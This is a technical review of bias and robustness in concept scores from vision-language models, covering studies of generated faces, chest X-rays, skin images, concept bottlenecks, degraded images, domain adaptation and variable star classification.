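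Many studies show only that a word and a group are associated in a model. For example, in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings to tell women from men in celebrity photographs. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" in an embedding moved the classifier toward "male", and strengthening "blonde" moved it toward "female". The men in the photographs may have worn glasses more often, so this doesn't show that CLIP's "glasses" score is too high for men. A test of invariance would have to compare the scores of people who are alike on the concept, such as a man and a woman who both wear glasses.

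### Faces that differ in one respect

Generated images make it possible to compare such people. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 generated faces. The image generator turned each of 100 random faces into six versions, a woman and a man of each of three races (Asian, Black and White), that were otherwise as similar as possible. Each version had 30 variants that differed in age, smile, lighting or pose. Nine people rated every image on each attribute, and their ratings suggest that the changes worked equally well in all groups. Researchers can therefore compare a Black woman and a White man with the same degree of smile and the same lighting.

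Hausladen and colleagues scored the faces with prompts for traits that matter in psychological theories of first impressions, such as warmth and competence. The score for "friendly" was a difference between two similarities:

score = cos(image, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(image, "a photo of a person")

They subtracted the second term because even the neutral prompt produced higher scores for some groups. Images of Asian women had significantly higher similarities to "a photo of a person" than images of all other groups, and images of Black men had significantly lower ones. This may be the clearest failure of invariance in the study. Every image shows one person, so the average scores should be the same in all groups. Concept detectors often use the raw similarity, so a shift like this would remain in their scores. Subtracting the neutral score removes the shift only if it is equally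 large for both prompts.

Differences also remained after the subtraction. As faces went from a frown to a smile, the scores for warmth and competence rose most steeply for Black women. Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling most broadly. If we treat the degree of smiling as the construct, this is a difference in loadings. Averaging over all expressions would hide much of it.

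However, the prompts didn't ask about smiling. A generated face has no true level of competence to match on, so we can't say which group's score is right. The experiment does show that the score depends on race and gender when the other attributes are held nearly constant. The same images would allow a proper test with the prompt "a photo of a smiling person", because the degree of smiling is known. We could then estimate each group's intercept and loading with the regression for labeled scores.

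Replacing one face with another from the same group changed the scores more than changing race or gender did. Smiling also affected them more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. For a single photograph, the group may therefore matter less than the particular face or expression. But over thousands of photographs, the differences between individual faces average out and the group shift remains.

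In two collections of real photographs, with 38,744 and 14,630 faces, the groups overlapped much more than among the generated faces, and the distinctive age pattern for Black women disappeared. Hausladen and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled expressions, lighting and poses, which is plausible. CLIP might also react to something peculiar to the generated faces, though several standard bias measures were similar for generated and real faces. The generated groups also differed slightly in brightness, and the results come from a single version of CLIP.

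### Where the associations come from

CLIP learns from captioned images, so the cause may lie in the captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images on which several CLIP models were trained. It used software to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in the images. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57 percent higher than in the collection as a whole. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher, and the share of those perceived as Black was 51 percent higher. The shares of those perceived as White and East Asian were each 22 percent lower.

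They then checked whether such imbalances predict what CLIP does. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor", they took the captioned images that showed only women or only men and computed the share with women. They compared this share with a measure of CLIP's gender bias:

bias = (average score for women − average score for men) / standard deviation of the scores

A linear fit explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the images scored, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't White.

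CLIP could learn this bias from its captioned training images. If most images captioned "sailor" show men, features that indicate a man help CLIP match an image to that caption, so training raises the "sailor" score for men in general. But the evidence is correlational, because Girrbach and colleagues didn't retrain CLIP on altered captions to see whether the bias changed.

In ordinary photographs, their bias measure also shows only an association, since the men may more often be standing on ships. But one of their three image sets was the generated faces from Hausladen and colleagues' experiment. These are cropped faces with no ship in view, and each woman's face has a matching man's face. The correlation with the captions was at least 0.75 for these faces too. CLIP therefore seems to give some faces a higher "sailor" score because they look male, when nothing else in the image suggests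 a sailor. This may be a reasonable guess about someone's job, but it is wrong as a description of the image.

### Chest X-rays by sex, age and race

In medicine, experts can label the concept, so researchers can compare errors among patients with the same label. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that started from CLIP's weights and was trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. CheXzero scores an image by comparing it with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". They turned these scores into yes-or-no answers with a threshold chosen on separate data, then compared the share of missed cases between groups.

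The study tested the model on 39,053 physician-labeled X-rays from a Spanish hospital and examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. Its miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings, and by 24.1 points for "multiple nodules". The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. It was 100 points for "tracheostomy tube", but only 163 images showed one, and presumably few of those patients were young adults.

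The largest collection, with 357,167 images from Boston, gives a clue to the kind of failure. Yang and colleagues looked at the label "no finding", where a false positive means the model called an ill patient healthy. False positive rates were higher for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and higher still in combined groups such as Black women. Groups with more false positives had fewer false negatives.

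In an invented example, suppose that healthy patients' "no finding" scores average two standard deviations above those of ill patients, with the threshold halfway between:

| | Ill patients called healthy | Healthy patients called ill |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Group with every score half a standard deviation higher | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Group with half the loading, centered on the same threshold | 30.9% | 30.9% |

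A difference in intercepts raises one error rate and lowers the other, while a lower loading can raise both. The Boston results look more like a difference in intercepts.

However, even a perfect detector of abnormality could produce the same pattern. "Ill" covers everything from a faint shadow to a collapsed lung, and young patients with that label may be less ill than old ones. Healthy old patients may also have more wear and tear than healthy young ones. Young people's X-rays would then look healthier within both labels. Matching patients on a yes-or-no label therefore doesn't guarantee that they are alike on the construct being measured.

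Yang and colleagues' comparison with radiologists suggests that differences in case severity don't fully explain the gaps. On 666 labeled X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did, even though they saw the same mix of mild and severe cases. However, the labels also came from radiologists, so errors that radiologists in general make about one group would not show up. The sample is also small once divided by race and sex. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, can't reflect so few patients and probably come from treating 1,000 random resamplings of the data as separate observations.

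Race was recorded only in the Boston and Stanford collections, so the 48 findings from Spain can't be compared by race. Software extracted the Boston labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels may contain errors that differ between groups.

CheXzero's embeddings contain information about race that could lead the model to score groups differently. A linear classifier using the embeddings could tell Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than chance at judging race from the same images. This doesn't prove that the disease scores depend on that information. Gaps between groups also aren't unique to zero-shot scores. A network trained on disease labels had larger gaps than CheXzero on the Boston data and generally smaller ones on the four other collections.

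Written cases let researchers change a patient's stated group while keeping the illness fixed. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three language models, including GPT-5, on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompting produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. Asking the models to reason step by step left none, although this doesn't prove that the models treated the groups equally. The models gave diagnoses, not concept scores, but the same method would work for any concept detector that reads text.

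### Skin concepts and missing labels

Skin photographs are one of the few kinds of data with both concept labels and group labels. The SkinCon data set labels 48 concepts, such as "ulcer" and "nodule", in photographs from Fitzpatrick17k and Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which both record skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, from light to dark. Hugging Face's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* describes a model that learned from dermatology images and text in the medical literature and scores such concepts zero-shot. The model's average AUC over 21 of the SkinCon concepts was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for CLIP, and its developers found that it performed evenly on light, intermediate and dark skin.

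This is encouraging, but AUC can't reveal a difference in intercepts, such as a "brown" score that is too high for every photograph of dark skin. Such a difference seems a realistic worry for color concepts.

The samples are also small. Of the 1,607 photographs in the comparison, 283 show dark skin. A concept that appears in only 30 photographs, the minimum for inclusion, would appear in about five of those 283 if it were spread evenly, which is too few to estimate a loading well. But the intercept depends on photographs without the concept, and about 278 of the dark-skin photographs would lack it. A researcher could therefore test the intercepts on existing data, even for rare concepts.

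Newer models are usually compared on their highest-scoring images, which tells us still less about groups. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94 percent of the 50 skin images its model scored highest for "pigment network" showed one, compared with 80 percent for MONET and 52 percent for CLIP. A model can do well on this measure even if it ranks every clear case on dark skin just below its top 50.

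### Gender information in a concept bottleneck

The head of a concept bottleneck receives scores for things like "a stove", not the image of the person's face. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects against group differences, using imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things. The study used 20,792 photographs of 200 activities, with about as many men as women overall. A language model proposed the concepts, CLIP scored them, and a sparse linear head predicted the activity.

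Their measure, bias amplification, is how much more the predicted activities reveal about gender than they would if the model's errors were random. It takes three steps:

1. Measure how accurately one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activity alone.
2. Replace some of the true activity labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measure how accurately one can guess gender from those.
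3. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Even the true labels give some information about gender, because some activities show mostly women or mostly men. Guessing the more common gender for each activity would be right 61.54 percent of the time. Amplification is the additional gender information in the model's predictions, which would arise, for instance, if the model tended to label women at a stove "cooking" and men at a stove "frying".

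The table gives accuracy first and bias amplification second. In adversarial debiasing, a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's output, and the model is trained to make those predictions inaccurate.

| Model | Before debiasing | After adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, no concepts | 30.74%, 7.12% | – |
| Ordinary network on CLIP embeddings | 44.10%, 8.68% | 42.83%, 7.21% |
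| Concept bottleneck, sparse head | 41.51%, 8.19% | 40.06%, 6.87% |
| Concept bottleneck, top-k filter | 43.35%, 7.84% | 42.69%, 6.29% |

The plain bottleneck lowered amplification by only half a point, leaving it above zero-shot CLIP's. Tong and colleagues attribute this to leakage. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The strongest ones, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but the weakest 307 together weighed about as much as the top eight. Using only the top 25, the model changed its answer to "cooking". The many small scores seem to carry a pattern that has little to do with the concepts' names, and this pattern can include gender.

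The proposed remedy, a top-k filter, keeps each image's k highest concept scores and sets the rest to zero. It requires no gender labels. Combined with adversarial debiasing, it reduced amplification by 28 percent compared with the ordinary network but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

Removing gendered concepts worked less well. Tong and colleagues removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most gendered and retrained the head, but amplification didn't fall. This surprised them, but a retrained head can recover the removed information from the other scores, because their models had many more concepts than the 512 numbers in CLIP's image embedding. Keeping the old head and setting the removed scores to zero reduced amplification by only 0.3 points.

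None of this tests invariance directly, because bias amplification concerns the predicted activity, not the concept scores. Even perfectly invariant scores would help predict gender if the women in the photographs stood in kitchens more often than the men. A direct test would compare "stove" scores between photographs of men with a stove and photographs of women with a stove. imSitu also labels the objects and places in each scene, so some of the necessary concept labels may already exist.

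### Detecting the groups themselves

Texts rarely come with labels for the groups they mention or the people who wrote them. One could try to supply these labels with a detector trained on another data set. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, tested whether such detectors transfer between data sets. They trained concept activation vectors and concept bottleneck models on language model embeddings to detect attributes such as gender, religion and disability.

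The concept activation vectors detected gender in a collection of short biographies with an F1 score of 0.91 when trained on other biographies from the same collection, but 0.45 when trained on different data. For the bottleneck models, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.11. On online comments, most of which mention no group, the scores were only 0.38 and 0.43 even when the training and test data came from the same data set.

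These drops may overstate how much of the concept is lost. A detector trained on comments that rarely mention a gender may learn to predict "absent" unless the evidence is strong, and then miss many cases in biographies, where every text has a gender label. Changing the threshold could correct that, but it wouldn't help a detector that no longer responds to gender, and F1 doesn't distinguish these two problems. In another case, the concept itself changed. Detectors trained to identify mentions of race scored at most 0.08 on tweets labeled for whether they were written in African American English.

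An unreliable group detector also makes invariance tests more likely to miss real differences between groups. Suppose a researcher uses a detector to sort texts into two equal groups, and it mislabels a quarter of each. If these mistakes are unrelated to the concept scores, the difference in intercepts will look half as large as it is.

### When people label one group differently

The people who label the concept may treat groups differently. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness* that a model trained on such labels is very likely to reproduce the bias.

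Suppose people rate photographs for friendliness from 1 to 5. Two groups smile equally, but the raters give one an average of 4.0 and the other 3.6. A detector trained on these ratings returns a fifth of the rating, so its average scores are 0.80 and 0.72. The detector passes a test that regresses score on rating, because both groups have the same intercept and loading. It fails a test that regresses score on the degree of smiling, because the second group's scores are 0.08 too low. An unbiased detector would fail the first test and pass the second.

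The right regression depends on what "friendly" means. If it means the impression a face makes on these raters, the detector is accurate and the gap comes from the raters' judgments. If it means how friendly the person is, neither the ratings nor the smile is a good enough standard, and testing the detector would require other evidence, such as reports from people who know them. A concept's name doesn't settle which meaning is intended, so the detector's builders have to specify it before anyone can test the detector.

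Booth and colleagues recommend training the raters, choosing a diverse panel and monitoring how well its members agree. Low agreement is a sign that the labels are unreliable. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label perceived race in a sample of images, their agreement was only 0.654, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even the group labels in such studies are uncertain. High agreement is less informative, because raters who share a prejudice will agree with each other.

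An experiment can expose a prejudice that raters share. If they rate generated faces that have the same degree of smiling and differ only in race, any consistent difference in their ratings comes from the raters. Researchers could estimate that difference and correct for it when they use the same people's labels to test a detector. This works for concepts that are visible in a face. But redness on dark skin can be hard for even a dermatologist to see, so researchers would have to check those labels against evidence other than the photograph.

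## What happens to concept scores when images are degraded or come from a new domain?

Blur, noise and missing pixels can reorder a model's concept scores almost completely, sometimes even when a person can still easily see what is in the picture. A new domain, such as data from another telescope, can disrupt the scores just as badly. Researchers have tried dropping unstable concepts, removing misleading ones and adapting the detectors to the new data. These repairs often raise label accuracy, but that doesn't show that the scores mean what they did before.

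### Scoring the same picture twice

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) scored the same images before and after degrading them, using three concept bottleneck models that share one version of CLIP. For ImageNet, the label-free model and a post-hoc model, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network, both use a list of 4,589 phrases. The third model, DCBM, cuts training images into segments and groups similar ones. Each of its 2,048 ImageNet concepts is one of these groups, so it has example images instead of a name.

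Zhang and colleagues built all three models on clean images and then froze them. They damaged the test images of ImageNet and CUB in ten ways, each at five severities. Four were standard (motion blur, Gaussian noise, fog and JPEG compression) and six imitated faulty sensors, for example with dead pixels, missing scan lines or a covered patch. These are the averages over the ten types at the worst severity:

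| | DCBM | Label-free | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: label accuracy, clean and damaged | 70%, 27% | 75%, 35% | 72%, 32% |
| ImageNet: images whose top concept changed | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| ImageNet: rank correlation of all concept scores | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| CUB: label accuracy, clean and damaged | 76%, 16% | 75%, 23% | 78%, 29% |
| CUB: images whose top concept changed | 100% | 94% | 89% |
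| CUB: rank correlation of all concept scores | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

A change in the top concept is not always serious, since a list of 4,589 phrases probably contains many near-synonyms, but the low rank correlations are harder to dismiss. Even at the mildest severity, the label-free model's top concept on ImageNet changed in 48 to 61 percent of images, depending on the type of damage, while its accuracy was still between 62 and 72 percent.

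Image damage seems to change the embeddings much less than the concept scores, but still enough to cause much of the loss in accuracy. The average cosine similarity between an image's clean and damaged embeddings was 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CUB. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage shows mainly in the concept scores, but this seems to understate the change in the embeddings. A similarity of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, and they also tested an ordinary linear classifier, which reads the embeddings without any concepts. At the middle severity, this classifier lost 23 points of accuracy on ImageNet and the three concept models lost 22 to 25. On CUB, the classifier lost 22 points, while the post-hoc model lost 27, the label-free model 35 and DCBM 41. The concept layer therefore seems to add to the loss for bird species but hardly at all for ImageNet's broader classes.

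Some of the score changes may be correct, such as when a covered patch hides the part that a concept describes. Noise and mild blur are better tests because they usually leave that part visible.

### How a small change reverses a decision

Zhang and colleagues test DCBM on a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. When 7 percent of the photograph's pixels are missing at random, the bird is still easy to recognize, but the model's answer changes to "American egret".

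DCBM passes its 2,048 concept scores through a softmax, so the resulting scores sum to 1 and average about 0.0005. For the cockatoo, the top concept's score fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. DCBM standardizes each score using that concept's mean and standard deviation on clean images before passing it to the head. The standard deviation here was only 0.00003, so the standardized score fell from +4.4 to +1.6. The head multiplies the standardized score by a fixed weight, so this concept's contribution to "cockatoo" also shrank by almost two thirds.

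The change was small in raw units but large compared with how much the concept normally varies between clean images, and only the second comparison affects the label. Standardization makes the change visible but isn't really the cause, since a head applied to the raw scores could produce the same result with weights about 30,000 times as large. The two models without a softmax also reorder their concepts, though somewhat less.

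The softmax does explain why some common monitors would miss the problem. These monitors track the sum of the numbers, their length as a vector, or their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. The sum is always 1. Length and entropy don't depend on which concept has which number, so they are the same for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. DCBM's numbers are also so nearly equal that length and entropy hardly change even when the numbers themselves do. At the worst severity, the length changed by less than 0.1 percent and the entropy by less than 0.001.

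Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the ranking instead. They could measure changes in rank because they had a clean copy of every image, which a deployed system lacks. A practical monitor might average each concept's standardized score over the last thousand images and raise an alarm if the average moves away from zero, but this could also happen simply because different birds were appearing in the images.

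An explanation can also change badly when the predicted label stays correct. When Zhang and colleagues applied motion blur to the same cockatoo image, the concepts were reshuffled just as visibly, but the model still classified it as a "sulphur-crested cockatoo".

### Keeping only the stable concepts

Some concepts move much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a shift score for each concept k:

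dₖ = average of |score of k on the damaged image − score of k on the clean image|

The average covers many training images, all ten types of damage and all five severities, and uses the scores before the softmax. On ImageNet, most of DCBM's concepts have a dₖ near 0.05, while the least stable reach about 0.12. Zhang and colleagues dropped the concepts with the highest dₖ and trained a new head on the rest, using only clean images. The table shows accuracy on test images damaged at the middle severity.

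| | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Gain from dropping unstable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | 1.3 points |
| ImageNet, label-free | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | 1.1 points |
| ImageNet, post-hoc | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | 0.7 points |
| CUB, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 9.5 points |
| CUB, label-free | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 3.2 points |
| CUB, post-hoc | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 1.8 points |

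Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on CUB, which lost 1.6 points. Random subsets of the same size always did worse than the full set, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer concepts. The gain also held for a type of damage that Zhang and colleagues had left out when computing dₖ. The new head is essential, because accuracy collapsed when they kept the old head and fixed the dropped concepts at their averages.

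This resembles psychologists dropping a question that works differently in two groups, but it is easier in one respect. Psychologists need anchor questions because they can't observe whether the groups differ in extraversion. Here, each damaged image has a clean version of the same bird, so anchors are unnecessary.

Dropping a concept from a model can lose more than dropping a question from a questionnaire. A psychologist who drops the party question still has three others that measure extraversion, but an engineer who drops "yellow crown" may have nothing else in the model that measures the crown, so a reviewer can no longer check it. The remaining concepts can replace the missing one only for predicting the species. Zhang and colleagues chose how many concepts to keep by label accuracy, which doesn't account for whether people want to inspect a concept.

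dₖ is also a blunt measure of invariance. Suppose noise lowers one concept's score by 0.05 in every image, and raises another's by 0.05 in half the images and lowers it by 0.05 in the rest. Both have a dₖ of 0.05, but adding a constant repairs the first and can't repair the second. A detector that returns 0.5 for every picture has a perfect dₖ of 0. Dividing dₖ by the concept's standard deviation on clean images would expose such unresponsive detectors. Zhang and colleagues do this only for the post-hoc model on CUB, whose concepts have no common scale.

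In DCBM, a concept's instability comes partly from how the model obtained the concept. The least stable concepts tend to come from thin, low-resolution pieces of images. Shrinking the example image behind a stable concept to 16 pixels on its short side raised the median dₖ from 0.044 to 0.106. An unstable score may therefore mean that the concept needs a better detector, which would keep the concept available for review.

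These results come from one version of CLIP and from simulated damage, so real sensor faults may behave differently.

### Removing concepts that describe the background

A concept can also be stable but irrelevant to the decision. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses Waterbirds, an image collection in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land, so models trained on it tend to learn the background. Six people reviewed the concepts of two trained models and marked those that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" and "forest". The table gives accuracy for the worst group, the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy. PIP-Net is a model whose concepts are typical image patches.

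| | Post-hoc model | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removed, then retraining with CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Simply removing the background concepts made the post-hoc model worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it had relied on the background so heavily that the few remaining concepts weren't enough for accurate predictions. Ordinary retraining helped a little, but the model then relied on new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the old ones.

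Their own method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It first looks up how strongly each training image scores on them. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairs of background scores and bird labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the estimated probability that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

weight = η / (1 − η)

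In an invented example, half the birds are waterbirds and 95 percent of all birds are on their usual background. Waterbirds on land are 2.5 percent of the real pairs and 25 percent of the shuffled ones, so each image of one gets a weight of 10. Images of waterbirds on water get about 0.5. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the bird. Finally, CBDebug blends pictures of removed concepts into some low-weight images, so an image of a waterbird on a lake may also contain some bamboo.

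The gains are large but can vary widely. The post-hoc model's 51.9 percent has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. When a language model marked the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on a task with celebrity photographs from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent.

For the post-hoc model, CBDebug retrains only the head, so the concept scores don't change. If "duck-like body" scored higher over water before retraining, it still does afterwards. The head may learn to rely on that score less, but the score is no more accurate for a person who reads it. The weights come from the "beach" and "forest" scores, so they are only as reliable as those detectors.

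### Adapting a model without labels

CBDebug needs labeled training images and a person who knows which concepts are irrelevant. CONDA (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model while it is in use, and needs only unlabeled images from the new domain and summary statistics of the old concept scores.

Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. A low-level shift, such as noise, should leave the distribution of concept scores unchanged. A concept-level shift, such as a change of background, alters that distribution but should leave the distribution of predicted labels unchanged. They list three ways for a model to fail and give CONDA a step for each:

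1. The detectors react to a low-level shift. CONDA adjusts the concept vectors until the scores within each class resemble the old scores for that class.
2. The head gives wrong labels after a concept-level shift. CONDA retrains the head on the new images.
3. The concepts don't contain enough information for the new domain. CONDA adds a few new concept vectors with their own small head, and software then looks for names for them.

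All three steps need labels, so CONDA guesses them. It runs zero-shot CLIP (or a similar model) and a linear classifier trained on the old domain's embeddings, and takes the answer of whichever is more confident. In the first step, it measures how far an image's concept scores are from the old average for each class, taking into account how the scores vary together. It then lowers

log(distance to the guessed class / average distance to the other classes)

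and adds a penalty for moving the concept vectors far from where they started.

The table gives average accuracy on the new domain before and after adaptation. In this version of Waterbirds, every bird is on its usual background in the old domain and on the wrong one in the new domain. In MetaShift, cats and dogs appear with their usual furniture or vehicles in the old domain and with shelves in the new one. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals. The model with learned concepts finds its concept vectors without names. The last column shows the accuracy of the better of CONDA's two sources of guesses.

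| New domain | Post-hoc | Learned concepts | Label-free | Better source of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 82.6%, 84.4% | 89.8%, 85.1% | 81.2%, 84.6% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 51.5%, 53.9% | 72.3%, 70.8% | 52.2%, 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Waterbirds | 32.0%, 60.7% | 45.0%, 61.1% | 46.2%, 62.7% | 61.1% |
| MetaShift | 84.5%, 93.7% | 90.5%, 93.8% | 83.7%, 93.9% | 94.7% |
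| Camelyon17 | 89.7%, 91.2% | 95.0%, 92.5% | 91.8%, 93.2% | 93.7% |

The gain of almost 29 points on Waterbirds is large, but with one exception the adapted models end up within three points of the last column. CONDA seems mostly to train the concept model to reproduce the guesses. This helps when the guesses are more accurate than the model and hurts when they are less accurate, as with the learned concepts on three of the five data sets. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. In a harsher case they report, with severe noise added to MetaShift, zero-shot CLIP was only 70.5 percent accurate, and the first two steps lowered the post-hoc model's accuracy from 89.0 to 67.6 percent.

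The explanations also change. On Waterbirds, land concepts began to count in favor of "waterbird" after adaptation. Choi and colleagues consider this a success because waterbirds in the new domain are on land. The new explanation does describe the adapted model correctly, but both it and the original are wrong about what makes a bird a waterbird, because they rely on the background. The third step looks more promising, because three of the five new concepts on Waterbirds were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak".

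### Equal distributions and equal meanings

CONDA's first step treats a change in the distribution of concept scores as an error and tries to remove it. But measurement invariance only requires that the distribution stay the same among images with the same true level of the concept. If fewer birds in the new domain have yellow crowns, an invariant detector's overall distribution of scores should change, and forcing it back to the old one damages the detector.

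Suppose a "yellow crown" detector works equally well in spring and autumn. It averages 0.20 without a yellow crown and 0.26 with one, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and a score above 0.23 counts as a yellow crown. In spring, 90 percent of the photographed birds of one species have yellow crowns. In autumn, half are young birds whose crowns aren't yellow yet. The average score for the species then falls from 0.254 to 0.230. The simplest way to align the averages is to add 0.024 to every autumn score:

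| Autumn photographs | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the species | 0.230 | 0.254 |
| Hits | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| False alarms | 6.7% | 38.2% |
| Birds reported with a yellow crown (true share: 50%) | 50% | 69% |

Label accuracy may well improve, because higher crown scores make the model more likely to name the right species. But the detector describes many young birds wrongly, and anyone who follows the scores over the year will miss much of the change. CONDA limits how far it moves the concept vectors, so its effect may be smaller than in this example, but it pulls the scores in the same direction. Choi and colleagues note that the alignment is safe if the share of each class doesn't change much. In the example, the change happens within the species, so the species' share can stay the same.

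*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of change, in which hidden subgroups become more or less common. It shows that two standard corrections give wrong answers when this happens. One assumes that a given image still has the same chance of each label, and the other assumes that each class still looks the same. Class-by-class alignment relies on something close to the second assumption.

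Their alternative leaves the measurements alone and updates the shares of the subgroups:

new chance of a label ∝ Σ (chance of the label given image and subgroup) × (old chance of the subgroup given the image) × (new share / old share)

The sum runs over the subgroups, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If the share of young birds rises from 10 to 50 percent, and that of adults falls from 90 to 50, the factors are 5 for young birds and 0.56 for adults. A photograph that had a 20 percent chance of showing a young bird in spring then has a 69 percent chance in autumn. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the new shares can be estimated from unlabeled images. The images from the old domain must be labeled with the concepts and with a proxy for the subgroup, such as a patient's region as a proxy for income.

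This method assumes that each subgroup looks the same in both domains, so a new camera would make its results wrong. Alignment assumes roughly the opposite, that the birds are the same and the camera has changed. Either different birds or a different camera could lower the average score. Finding out which did requires labeling some of the new images for the concept and comparing their scores with those of old images that have the same label.

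### Finding the concept that failed

Supporters of concept bottleneck models hope that named concepts will at least show where a shift has occurred. Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, tested this idea with stars whose brightness varies. The model sorts them into six types using twelve concepts, such as the period of the variation and the star's color. The main version takes calculated values for these concepts from the Gaia space telescope's catalog, so it has no learned detectors.

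The model was 94.4 percent accurate on Gaia stars but only 17.5 percent accurate on stars from another survey, OGLE, because it put every OGLE star into the same class. Guessing would be about as accurate. Yin compared the surveys one concept at a time using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all cutoffs, between the two surveys' shares of stars below the same cutoff. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

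| Concept | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|
| Period | 0.07 |
| R31 (describes the shape of the brightness curve) | 0.75 |
| Stetson K (a variability index) | 0.89 |
| Certainty of the period | 0.99 |

The worst concept was the certainty of the period, because Yin calculated it differently for OGLE and Gaia. For OGLE, Yin used the probability that the signal is a false alarm. That probability wasn't available for Gaia, so Yin divided the period by its uncertainty, or set the value to 5.0 for three of the six types. Using one name for two quantities is a more basic problem than a difference in loadings or intercepts, and the comparison revealed it quickly.

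The other large values are harder to interpret because the statistic compares distributions without matching the stars, so a different mix of stars would also raise it. R31 was also missing for half of the Gaia stars, and Yin filled the gaps with one constant per type, which could account for part of the difference. Gaia scans the whole sky, so its catalog should contain many of OGLE's stars. Comparing the two surveys' values for the same star would test invariance directly, much as Zhang and colleagues do with pairs of clean and damaged images.

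Knowing which concepts had shifted didn't help Yin fix the model. Replacing the three worst concepts with values derived from OGLE left accuracy at about 17 percent, and replacing all twelve with the typical OGLE values for each star's true type didn't restore it either. This isn't very surprising, because the head had learned from Gaia's values and OGLE's are on a different scale. A better test would convert OGLE's values to Gaia's scale. Retraining the whole model on 60 percent of the OGLE data raised accuracy only to 53.3 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a random forest.

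A shift can also occur within one survey. The variance of R31 was 2.8 times as large among Gaia's faint stars as among brighter ones, probably because the telescope measures faint stars less precisely. If so, strict invariance fails, and the same R31 value is less reliable for a faint star than for a brighter one, even if it is right on average.

### Drawings and photographs

A drawing differs from a sharp photograph more than a blurred photograph does. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) compares models that learn their own concepts in one domain and are then tested in another. It measures concept fidelity, or how consistently a model finds the same concepts in images of the same class. Three older designs that were not trained for consistency scored 0.61 to 0.81 on datasets of digit images, but only 0.14 to 0.32 on datasets that mix photographs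 with art, clip art or sketches.

The method BotCL, which does have such training, scored higher on photographs (0.58) than on art (0.49) in one collection. In another, it scored lower on photographs (0.61) than on sketches (0.64) or clip art (0.73). Its score may be higher on clip art because such images leave out the clutter that varies between photographs.

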